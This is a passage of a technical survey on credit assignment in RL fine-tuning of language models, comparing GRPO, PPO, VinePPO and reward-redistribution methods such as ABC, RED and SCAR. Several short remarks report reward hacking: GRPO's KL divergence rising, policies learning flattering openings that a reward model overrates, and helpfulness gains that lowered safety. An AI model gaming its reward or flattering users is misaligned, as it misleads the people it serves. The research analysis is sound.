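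In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one math question from a 7-billion-parameter model and computed the gradient of each. The squared distance from the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to response length. If the true gradient stays the same size, a 23,000-token response has about 46 times the noise variance of a 500-token one, so an equally precise update needs about 46 times as many responses.

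Wei and colleagues measured the gradient's noise-to-signal ratio, which is its variance divided by the squared size of its average, in two simulated control tasks. When they lengthened the tasks from 5 to 200 actions, the ratio rose from 13 to 533 in one and from 144 to 4,032 in the other.

GRPO reduces the noise from long responses by dividing each response's loss by its length. As a result, each token in a wrong 10,000-token response gets a hundredth of the penalty that it would get in a wrong 100-token response. The updates also shrink as responses grow during training. He et al. propose weights that fall with length but always add up to the same total, which keeps the size of the update steady. With this change, DAPO reached the same accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle in 375 steps instead of 1,000. They call their estimate unbiased, but the derivation treats length as fixed. In practice,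 the policy determines when a response ends, so length and gradient can be correlated, and the weights can still favor short responses.

### RLOO against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a learned reward model in each case. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference responses. These are the shares of comparisons that each method won:

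| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, one response per prompt | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value model as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The two middle rows are the closest to a controlled test of per-token credit. Both methods use one response per prompt. REINFORCE gives every token in the response the same credit, while the other method subtracts a different predicted value at each token, which is equivalent to PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. The results are nearly equal on two of the three tasks, and REINFORCE is three points ahead on the third. For short responses scored by a reward model, a learned baseline at each token evidently added little.

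PPO's low scores are weaker evidence. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote dialogue replies averaging 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests the run went wrong, perhaps because the value model was badly initialized. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, as expected if the value model predicted poorly. They did not test a pretrained value model, and VC-PPO and VAPO later used one to beat methods without a value model on long math problems.

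On preference tasks, however, methods that give every token in a response equal credit have remained in use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO training on prompts for writing, role-play and question answering as well as math and code. *REINFORCE++* (2025) compared several methods without a value model, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. REINFORCE++ subtracts an average over the whole batch, so it does not need a group of responses to each prompt. It scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four. GRPO's divergence from the reference model rose much faster, which the paper interprets as reward hacking. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study reward hacking, so their win rates do not show how RLOO behaves in longer training.

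### What one score can teach in principle

Process supervision labels individual steps, while outcome supervision labels only the result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the gap between them is modest under certain conditions, so a single score may contain enough information even without step labels.

They assume that the score is the sum of hidden step rewards. Given a set of responses with only total scores, one can fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing it so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. One can then use these fitted rewards as if people had labeled the steps. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated performance is at most of the order of

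$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of scored responses, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. The coverage $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. The true step rewards must be among the candidates, and the state must contain everything that matters for the future.

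$C$ concerns single steps, which is surprising because the fitted rewards match only totals. An error of +5 at one step could cancel an error of −5 at another. Jia and colleagues show that this cannot happen often when many paths pass through the same state, because the same continuation can follow any of them. If the errors on the paths into that state differed, the error on the continuation could not cancel them all, and some of the totals would be wrong.

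This argument is much weaker for text, because the state is the entire text so far and no two different paths meet in the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then becomes coverage of entire responses. If a new policy makes each token of some 1,000-token response just 1% more likely than the old one did, $C$ is already about 21,000, and the bound requires 21,000 times as many responses as with $C = 1$. The extension to preference data has the same limitation, and its bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

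The theorem also applies to learning from a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when the policy collects its own data, outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback on some problems. Neither result establishes whether one credit for the whole response is enough for language models, and neither analyzes giving every step equal credit. The method Jia and colleagues analyze learns a separate reward for each step from the totals, so their theorem supports dividing up a score at least as much as it supports leaving it whole.

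When final outcomes are available for sampled continuations, the advantage of any policy can provably serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. Using the expected score after each step as the reward instead can lead to a worse policy.

### Step credit already present in GRPO

Equal credit within each response does not mean equal credit across a group. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, point out that responses to the same prompt often begin with the same tokens. For those tokens, the gradients are identical, so the update depends only on the average of the responses' credits. In the group of four above, before dividing by the standard deviation, these averages are:

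- "91 is", which all four responses share: 0
- "not prime", which three share: +0.17
- "it equals", which two share: +0.10
- "7 × 13", in one response: +0.50
- "3 × 31", in one response: −0.30

The random pushes on "91 is" cancel, and "not prime" gets positive credit overall even though one response containing it gives the wrong factors. In effect, each shared piece gets the average score of the responses that contain it, minus the group average. This equivalence is exact if all tokens in the group have equal weight and the algorithm makes one update per batch. With GRPO's original division by length, "91 is" would get a small negative push here, because the shortest response is also the worst.

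The implied credit is cruder than an advantage because it compares each piece with the average for the prompt, not with the piece before it. For example, "it equals" gets +0.10 even though the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.60 at that point. The calculation also adds no new information, since the sum is the ordinary GRPO update with its terms regrouped.

How much this helps depends on how long the responses stay identical. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math with groups of six responses and found at least some sharing in all but 12 of 6,700 groups. But a shared opening phrase is enough to count, and two responses that differ in one token share no credit after that token, even if they make the same argument. The shared portion grew as training went on and the policy became more predictable. Early in training, and in long responses to open-ended prompts, most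 tokens probably get only the plain score.

Sullivan and Koller argue that the regrouped formula gives a shared prefix too much weight because it counts the prefix once for each response that contains it. If three responses share a prefix and score 1, 0 and 0 in a group that averages 0.42, their average of 0.33 is below the group's, so the prefix gets negative credit three times, which makes the successful response less likely too. Their variant, λ-GRPO (this λ is unrelated to the one in GAE), divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share the token. Average accuracy over five math benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 55.8 without a KL penalty and from 53.9 to 57.4 with one. A smaller Llama model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other.

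GRPO's update is correct on average because it counts a shared prefix once for each response that contains it. A prefix that usually leads to low scores under the current policy should become less likely, and the number of responses containing it reflects how often the policy produces it. Dividing by that number biases the update toward exploring rare continuations, which may be worthwhile but doesn't improve credit assignment.

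### Rollouts from every step

A more direct way to get credit for each step is to create shared prefixes deliberately, rather than rely on responses that happen to share them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) splits each solution into reasoning steps and has the policy complete it several times from the start of each step. The average reward of these completions replaces the value model's prediction, and each token in a step gets the change in value over that step as its advantage. The rest of PPO stays the same.

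VinePPO uses nine rollouts per step by default. In the example about 91, with scores of 0 or 1, the standard error would then be about 0.19 for the +0.4 credit given to "not prime" and about 0.17 for the −0.1 given to "it equals". The second error is larger than the credit itself, so a single response gives only a rough estimate of that credit. But the estimates are unbiased, so the errors average out over many responses.

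Kazemnejad and colleagues tested 1.1- and 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. VinePPO beat PPO on both, and it reached PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and in up to three times less wall-clock time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so it was not just memorizing the training problems faster.

They also checked PPO's value network directly. From the same point in a solution, they sampled five possible next steps and estimated the true value of each with 256 rollouts. The value network identified the best step barely more often than the 20% expected from random picks. This agrees with the flat predictions that Li and colleagues later measured. A value model that cannot rank the possible next steps can still be useful as a baseline for the prompt.

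Rollouts from every step require much more generation. If a solution has ten steps of equal length, nine rollouts from the start of each produce about 50 times as much text as the solution itself. Because software can generate many continuations in parallel, the iterations were only about twice as slow as PPO's for the larger model and five times as slow for the smaller one. The amount of rollout text grows with the square of the solution's length, since a longer solution has both more starting points and longer continuations. At 100 steps, the rollouts contain about 450 times as much text as the solution, enough for GRPO to generate hundreds of additional complete responses instead.

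All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The procedure would also work with a learned reward model, because it needs only a score for each finished rollout, though the reward model would have to score every one. Whether the gains would carry over is less clear. Averaging over rollouts reduces sampling noise but not the reward model's systematic errors. If the reward model overrates flattering openings, the rollouts will give a precise estimate of how much such an opening raises the score, and the policy may learn to use one sooner. Ordinary chat replies also have no obvious steps, and their quality may depend on tone or completeness, which no single sentence determines.

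### Length, reward noise and sampling cost

For replies of a few hundred tokens scored by a learned reward model, the evidence favors giving every token equal credit. The direct comparisons show almost no benefit from a baseline at each token, and RLOO and GRPO don't need a value model, which takes extra memory and can fail. Zhang similarly calls equal credit crude but workable for shorter responses.

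For longer responses, the choice depends on how many can be generated per update. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the difference was at most 0.6 points with 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less compute than PPO for the same result. These are single training runs, and the value models had access to the hidden grading tests, which are not available in ordinary RLHF.

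A value model is therefore the better choice when attempts take a lot of time or compute; otherwise, larger groups are better. VinePPO suits solutions of moderate length that have recognizable steps and can be checked reliably. It is harder to use for agents, because restarting from turn 10 means restoring the files, web pages and other conditions as they were then. Zhang notes that feeding the earlier text back to the model doesn't restore them.

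Errors in the reward can be random or systematic. Random errors average out with more responses under any of these methods. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, RLOO's performance fell much less than that of a method that trains only on the best-scoring response, but this test did not include a method with finer credit. Dividing the score differently does not remove systematic errors, so the effort is better spent on improving the reward model.

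A small experiment can show whether noise in the gradient is the bottleneck at all. Wei and colleagues approximate the agreement between an update and the true gradient, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of responses, $\nu$ the noise relative to the signal, and $c$ the limit set by bias, which is close to 1 for equal credit. When $B$ is far below $\nu$, doubling it improves the agreement by about 40%. When $B$ is four times $\nu$, doubling it adds only about 5%. If doubling the number of responses hardly changes how much the policy learns per update, there is little noise left for finer credit to remove.

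## Dividing a finished score among the tokens

Reward redistribution divides the final score among the tokens or segments that preceded it. This produces a dense reward, which arrives at many points in the response instead of only at the end. The finer credit can reduce gradient noise without requiring more sampled responses. Most of the methods below need no new labels or training because they derive the shares from an existing reward model.

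### RUDDER and the ideal division

Reward redistribution goes back to RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019 for games and other tasks with delayed rewards. RUDDER trains an extra network to predict the final return from the steps so far, and gives each step a reward equal to the resulting change in the prediction. The method relies on return equivalence. Two reward schemes are return-equivalent if they give every policy the same expected total reward, which means they also have the same optimal policies.

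Many divisions have the same total, so RUDDER also defines the best one. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition that, after every action, the remaining rewards should sum to zero on average. Each action's reward is then the change it caused in the expected final score. For text with only a terminal reward, this change is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the advantage from the first section. In the earlier example about 91, the four chunks would get 0.5, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. These are the advantages computed there, except that the first chunk also gets the expected score of 0.5 from the prompt alone.

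An ideal division therefore needs the same values that PPO's value model tries to predict and that VinePPO estimates from rollouts. RREDCoT estimates them with the language model being trained. It splits a reasoning trace into segments and computes how much each segment raised two probabilities. One is the probability that the model gives the reference answer if it stops reasoning there, and the other is the probability that it goes on to write the reference solution:

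$$\sigma_t \propto \big[p(y^* \mid s_{t+1}) - p(y^* \mid s_t)\big] + \big[p(u^* \mid s_{t+1}) - p(u^* \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer, $u^*$ the reference solution and $\sigma_t$ the segment's share of the credit. The model only has to compute the probability of existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. Training runs took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as runs without redistribution. Estimating the values from rollouts took Ielanskyi and colleagues 100 GPU-hours for 30 competition problems.

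The RREDCoT experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 (90.8% to 85.0%) and AIME 2026 (47.5% to 44.2%), but lower on AIME 2025 (58.3% to 60.0%). Each test has 30 problems, so the differences amount to two problems or fewer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the score among tokens, because the GRPO run used a standard verifier, while the RREDCoT run appears to have used the probability of the reference answer as its reward.

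The method needs a reference solution, which limits it to tasks like mathematics. Even there, a trace that takes a different valid route from the reference may get little credit for its good steps. Ordinary chat usually has no reference, so the reward model is the only source of information.

### Attention weights

The simplest way to divide a reward model's score uses numbers that the network computes anyway. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, the internal state at each token is built partly from a weighted average over other tokens. The weights are called attention weights, and they add up to one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the attention weights from the last token, where the reward model computes its score, and use them as shares. They call the method attention-based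 credit (ABC):

$$r_t = m\,w_t\,R(x,y) + \begin{cases} (1-m)\,R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the attention on token $t$ in the network's last layer, averaged over the attention heads and rescaled so that the weights on the response add up to one. The mixing weight $m$ sets how much of the score to divide among the tokens. At $m = 0$ the whole score stays at the end of the response, and at $m = 1$ the method divides all of it. The method leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

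If the weights on the chunks about 91 are 0.05, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.6, the score of 1.0 becomes rewards of the same sizes. This adds almost no computation, but the policy and the reward model must tokenize text the same way. Attention weights are never negative, so all shares have the same sign as the score. A bad sentence in a good response therefore still gets a positive reward, which may be large if the reward model's attention is concentrated on that sentence.

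Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual terminal reward and with an even split, in which every token gets the same share. All three used PPO. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Policy | Terminal reward | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
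| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

These averages come from the same reward model that PPO was trained against. They show how quickly PPO raised the score, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better text. For the dialogue task, an independent automatic judge, AlpacaEval 2.0, rated ABC's response above that of the model trained with a terminal reward in 69% of comparisons.

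The even split did nearly as well as ABC on dialogue, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. In the movie review task, when responses had to be at least 90 tokens long, training with the terminal reward often collapsed, while the even split stayed stable. One likely reason is the fading described in the section on value models. Suppose a 100-token response scores 1.0, λ is 0.95 and the value model still predicts 0 everywhere. The first token gets an advantage of 0.006 with a terminal reward and about 0.2 with an even split, because the split puts some of the reward on nearby tokens, where it hardly fades. If this is the main reason, raising λ to 1 would also help, without dividing the score.

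Later results for ABC are mixed. In the experiments with RED, described next, ABC did worse than plain PPO on question answering. The SCAR paper, which presents a third method, reports trouble reproducing the summarization results and a switch to different software for that task.

### Differences between prefix scores

A reward model usually outputs its score at the last token, but the same output layer works at any token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, short for reward redistribution, apply it at every position and pay each token the change in score:

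$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including token $t$. Suppose the reward model's output is 0.1 for the bare prompt and 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0 after the four chunks about 91. The rewards are then 0.1, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. The same 0.1 is subtracted for every response to this prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is best.

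This again takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes its internal states at all positions in a single pass. Unlike ABC, RED can give negative credit to a chunk of a good response. Its division has the same form as RUDDER's ideal one, but uses the reward model's prefix scores in place of the true values. These scores can differ greatly from the true values, because ordinary reward models score prefixes poorly, as a later section shows.

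Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on question answering and summarization, using three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report the score from the reward model used in training and also GPT-4's comparisons with the model from before reinforcement learning. In the table below, the margin is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

| Task and base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
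|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED raised the reward in all six cases, but GPT-4's verdict improved clearly in only three and hardly changed in the others. The sizes of the gains don't match either. The reward barely moved for LLaMA's summaries while the margin more than doubled, and it rose by 1.66 for LLaMA 3's answers while the margin stayed the same. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, so a difference of ten points could be chance. RED probably helps PPO raise the reward faster, but the evidence that it improves the responses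 is much weaker.

In the same question-answering tests, ABC's reward was −0.428 with LLaMA and 2.482 with LLaMA 3, both below plain PPO's. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture how the reward model computes its score.

They also tested how much the accuracy of the division matters. They added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward to keep the sum the same. Even with noise as large as the typical variation among the rewards, training worked better than with the terminal reward. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. The result also fits the simpler explanation that PPO benefits from having rewards close to each token, almost regardless of how accurate they are.

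Another experiment used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With RLOO, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of responses that the harm model rated safe fell from 44% to 37%. A method that optimizes a reward more strongly also does more damage where that reward leaves something out.

### Shapley values

Both earlier methods use a single pass through the reward model. Another approach, which takes more compute, deletes parts of the response and measures how the score changes. Deleting one part at a time gives misleading results when parts depend on each other. If a response states twice that 91 is not prime, deleting either statement may leave the score unchanged, so both would get zero credit.

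The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, handles such cases by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added. *SCAR* applies it to RLHF. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat $N$ segments of the response as players in a game and give segment $i$ the credit

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of the other segments, $|S|$ is the number of segments in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only those segments are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in $S$ come before segment $i$ in a random order.

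Suppose a response has two segments, "91 is not prime" and "it equals 7 × 13". The first scores 0.6 alone, the second scores 0.2 alone, and the two together score 1.0. SCAR sets the score of an empty response to 0.

| Order of adding | "91 is not prime" | "it equals 7 × 13" |
|---|---|---|
| First segment, then second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second segment, then first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 |

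The shares add up to 1.0. The two segments are worth 0.2 more together than apart, and the Shapley value splits this bonus equally. It is the only division that always adds up to the total, gives equal credit for equal contributions, gives nothing to a segment that never changes the score, and, when two scoring rules are added together, gives each segment the sum of its shares under the two rules.

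These properties make the division fair as an explanation of a finished text, but the policy always writes from left to right. The first segment is already there when the policy chooses the second, so that choice adds 0.4. The Shapley value averages this 0.4 with the 0.2 from an order the policy never uses. RED would use only the first row of the table.

The number of sets doubles with each added segment. Ten segments need up to 1,024 scores, and a 53-token summary divided into tokens would need about nine quadrillion. To reduce this number, Cao and colleagues use phrases or sentences as segments in longer responses and compute an approximation called the Owen value. This method groups neighboring segments and adds or removes other groups only as a whole, so the number of scores grows with the square of $N$. In the summarization task, 1,000 training steps of a 1-billion-parameter model took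 48 GPU-hours with tokens as segments and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar.

To score a partial set of segments, SCAR replaces the missing ones with blanks. A reward model is rarely or never trained on such text, so its scores may be weak evidence of what the segments contribute. The method also can't use a verifier that checks only the final answer.

On test prompts, the average reward with SCAR was 9.27 for movie reviews, 4.35 for summaries and 7.31 for dialogue, compared with 6.86, 1.60 and 6.93 with a terminal reward. These scores again come from the reward model that the policy was trained to maximize. The differences were smaller when independent language models judged the outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the terminal reward in 61.2% of comparisons and to ABC's in 60.3%. For dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses to those from the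 terminal reward in 56.3% of comparisons and to ABC's in 54.9%.

The even split scored 6.17 on dialogue, below the terminal reward, although it had beaten the terminal reward in the ABC experiments, which used the same kind of policy and the same reward model. The ABC averages cover all of training, while SCAR's scores come from the end of training, so slower starts may explain part of the reversal. The reversal still suggests that results for these baselines depend heavily on the setup.

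SCAR can give tokens negative credit, and in one published example it does so sensibly. The example is a movie review that begins by describing scenes as "disturbing to sit through" and ends with "a deeply powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" +4.0 and gives several words in the opening negative credit. ABC assigns much of the credit for the same review to the final period.

### Gradient attribution

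The newest method estimates the effect of removing a token without removing it. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, last updated in October 2026, start from the change in the reward model's score when a neutral token replaces token $i$. Computing this directly takes one extra pass per token. They approximate it with the gradient of the score:

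$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top}\,(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The vector $e_i$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the reward model, and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the neutral token. The gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in the embedding, and the formula assumes the score keeps changing at that rate all the way to the full replacement. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for all tokens. The approximation can be far off because replacing a token is not a small change.

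The method, called P2T for process-to-token, works with any reward model that has a gradient, but Wu and colleagues tested it with process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. They used it to vary the credit within each step:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\,w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}$$

$R_s$ is the score of step $s$, the sum runs over the tokens of that step, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Every token gets the full step score plus a bonus, so the score is not really divided. If a 50-token step scores 0.8, its token rewards add up to 40.4. P2T adds each token's reward directly to that token's GRPO advantage, so the rewards don't accumulate in a return. In an algorithm that sums rewards, they would favor long steps.

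The evidence for P2T is stronger in one respect than for the other methods, because the tests check final answers to mathematics problems instead of using a reward model's score. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0 over seven benchmarks with GRPO alone, 50.6 when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8 with P2T. The process reward model's extra information therefore added 2.6 points, and the weighting within steps added another 3.2.

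The 3.2-point gain is surprising given how little the weighting changes. The weights in a step add up to one, so in a 50-token step the average bonus is 1% of the step score. Either a few tokens get most of the weight, or the gain partly reflects variation between runs. Repeated runs would help tell these apart.

The result also depends on the neutral token. The reward model's padding token gave 53.8, an all-zero embedding 51.4, and the end-of-response token 50.3, slightly worse than no weighting. Using the sign of $I_i$, so that harmful tokens in a good step get less credit, lowered the average to 52.6. With the weakest of three process reward models, P2T scored 50.0.

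Ielanskyi and colleagues doubt that attribution of this kind can work for credit assignment. They distinguish what contributed to a text from what contributed to its reward. In their measurements, gradients and one-at-a-time deletion gave very similar results, while RREDCoT agreed better with values estimated from rollouts. They argue that training already follows the gradient, so weighting by it again would add little. This objection doesn't apply directly to P2T, because they computed the gradients on the model that generated the text, whereas P2T uses the gradient of the reward model's score, which contains information about the reward. They speculate that the objection also applies to attention weights.

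The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Credit comes from | Extra computation | Negative credit in a good response | Depends on later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Length | None | No | Yes |
| ABC | Attention weights | Almost none | No | Yes |
| RED | Change in prefix score | Almost none | Yes | No |
| SCAR | Average effect of adding a segment | Many scores per response | Yes | Yes |
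| P2T | Step score and its gradient | One backward pass | No, within a good step | Until the end of the step |

### Does the division leave the best policy unchanged?

The papers on ABC, RED and SCAR all state that dividing the score does not change which policy is best. One argument is that if the shares always add up to the score, every response earns the same total as before, so each policy's expected total is unchanged. This is RUDDER's return equivalence. Cao and colleagues prove the same thing, although they present their proof as an application of potential-based shaping.

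The argument concerns the total reward over a whole response, but PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless only if the token cannot affect them, and with a divided score it can. ABC, for example, computes the shares after the response is complete, so the last token can change the first token's reward.

Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee that also covers this case. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original theorem in 1999. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, state it, the set of best policies does not change when one adds to each step a reward of the form

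$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in RLHF. Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theorem assumes the potential stays fixed during training.

The theorem works because the terms cancel. From token $t$ to the last token $T$, the added rewards are

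$$\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_{t+2}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_T)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potentials between $\Phi(s_t)$ and $\Phi(s_{T+1})$ cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the text before token $t$, so it is the same for every possible next token. But $\Phi(s_{T+1})$, the potential of the finished text, depends on what the policy writes. If the potential were 0.01 per token, for example, a 500-token response would earn 5 points just for its length. For tasks that end, the remedy is to set the final potential to 0, which Forbes and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Grześ. The return from token $t$ then changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the policy writes next, so the ranking of the possible next tokens stays the same.

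RED meets this condition. The potential is the reward model's score for unfinished text and 0 for finished text. Adding the shaping reward to the terminal reward gives $R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$ at every token, including the last. The guarantee holds even if the prefix scores are poor, because the theorem allows any function of the state as the potential.

ABC doesn't meet this condition, because its potential depends on tokens not yet written and so is not a function of the state. Chan and colleagues propose the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far as the potential. Suppose the policy has written "91 is not prime, it equals" and continues with "7 × 13" in one sample, scoring 1.0, and with "3 × 31" in another, scoring 0.2. If the attention weights on the text so far add up to 0.4 in both samples, the same unfinished text has a potential of 0.4 in the first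 and 0.08 in the second. RLHF samples its responses, so the text so far doesn't determine the rest, as it would under greedy decoding, where the policy always picks the most likely token.

This kind of failure is easy to spot with a condition from Forbes and colleagues, who call a shaping reward future-agnostic if the reward at step $t$ does not depend on any action after $t$. RED's differences meet this condition because each uses only the text up to that token. ABC, SCAR and the even split do not, because each token's share depends on the finished response.

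### A two-token counterexample

The following counterexample is original to this report and derived from ABC's formula. Suppose the policy has only the last token left to write and must choose between A and B. With A, the response scores 1.0 and the last token's share is 0.2. With B, it scores 0.8 and the share is 0.5.

| Last token | Total score | Share of the last token | Reward at the last token | Rewards at earlier tokens |
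|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An estimator that counts only rewards from the current token onward gives A 0.2 and B 0.4, so it ranks B higher even though B is the worse response. A's other 0.8 and B's other 0.4 went to earlier tokens, where they can't influence the choice between A and B. If the policy picks each half the time, an exact value model predicts 0.3 before the last token. The advantages are then −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B, and training makes B more likely. Changing λ makes no difference, because no tokens follow.

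Counting the whole response restores the right order, with 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. Prefix differences also restore it. If the text before the last token scores 0.5, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, and the gap stays at 0.2 for any other prefix score.

The reversal depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 1 from every score changes the totals to 0 and −0.2 and the last token's rewards to 0 and −0.1, so A then has the higher reward. If each token's reward is a share multiplied by the score, shifting every score by a constant can therefore change the direction of training.

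The same thing can happen with Shapley values. Suppose the policy has written "91 is not prime", which scores 0.6, and can next either give the factors or write "so it is composite". The factors would bring the total to 1.0 and get a Shapley share of 0.3. The restatement would bring the total to only 0.7, but because it scores 0.6 alone, its share would be the average of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35. The rewards from the last segment onward are therefore higher for the restatement, even though it adds only 0.1 to the total and the factors add 0.4.

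Leaving part of the score at the end reduces the risk. In the example with A and B, the order is right whenever the mixing weight is below 0.5. In the Shapley example, with the weight of 0.8 that Cao and colleagues used for reviews and dialogue, the factors get 0.44 and the restatement gets 0.42, so the better continuation scores slightly higher. With the weight of 1.0 that they used for summaries, it scores lower.

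Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, show that some shaping rewards leave the best policies unchanged even though no potential can produce them, so failing the condition doesn't prove that training goes wrong. How often real reward models produce reversals like the ones above is an open question. The distortion should be smallest near the start of a response, where most of the rewards are still to come, and largest near the end.

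Crediting every token with the whole total would be safe, but the division would then have no effect, because each token would get the full score, as it does under equal credit. Shares that depend on later text therefore cannot both guide individual tokens and keep the guarantee for rewards counted from the current token onward. Forbes and colleagues describe one possible repair, which adjusts a shaping reward whenever it would make a worse action look better. It requires separate value estimates for the original and the added rewards, and they tested it on a video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Accurate value estimates are hard to get for language models, and a team that had them would have little need to divide the score.

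### What a true potential can improve

A potential-based reward changes the return only by $-\Phi(s_t)$, so at λ = 1 it acts as a baseline. In the earlier RED example, the text before "it equals" scores 0.7, so the return from that point falls from 1.0 to 0.3. The true value also falls by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2, so the advantage stays at 0.1. Li and colleagues prove in general that the exact advantage does not change.

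A potential thus adds no information about the goal. It can only reduce noise or speed up learning, and only to the extent that prefix scores resemble the true values. If RED ends with a higher reward than PPO after the same number of steps, it probably optimized the same objective faster or more reliably. Chan and colleagues similarly say they did not necessarily expect ABC to produce large gains in final performance.

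With λ below 1, a potential can also do harm while the value model is still learning. The one-step error with shaping is

$$r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

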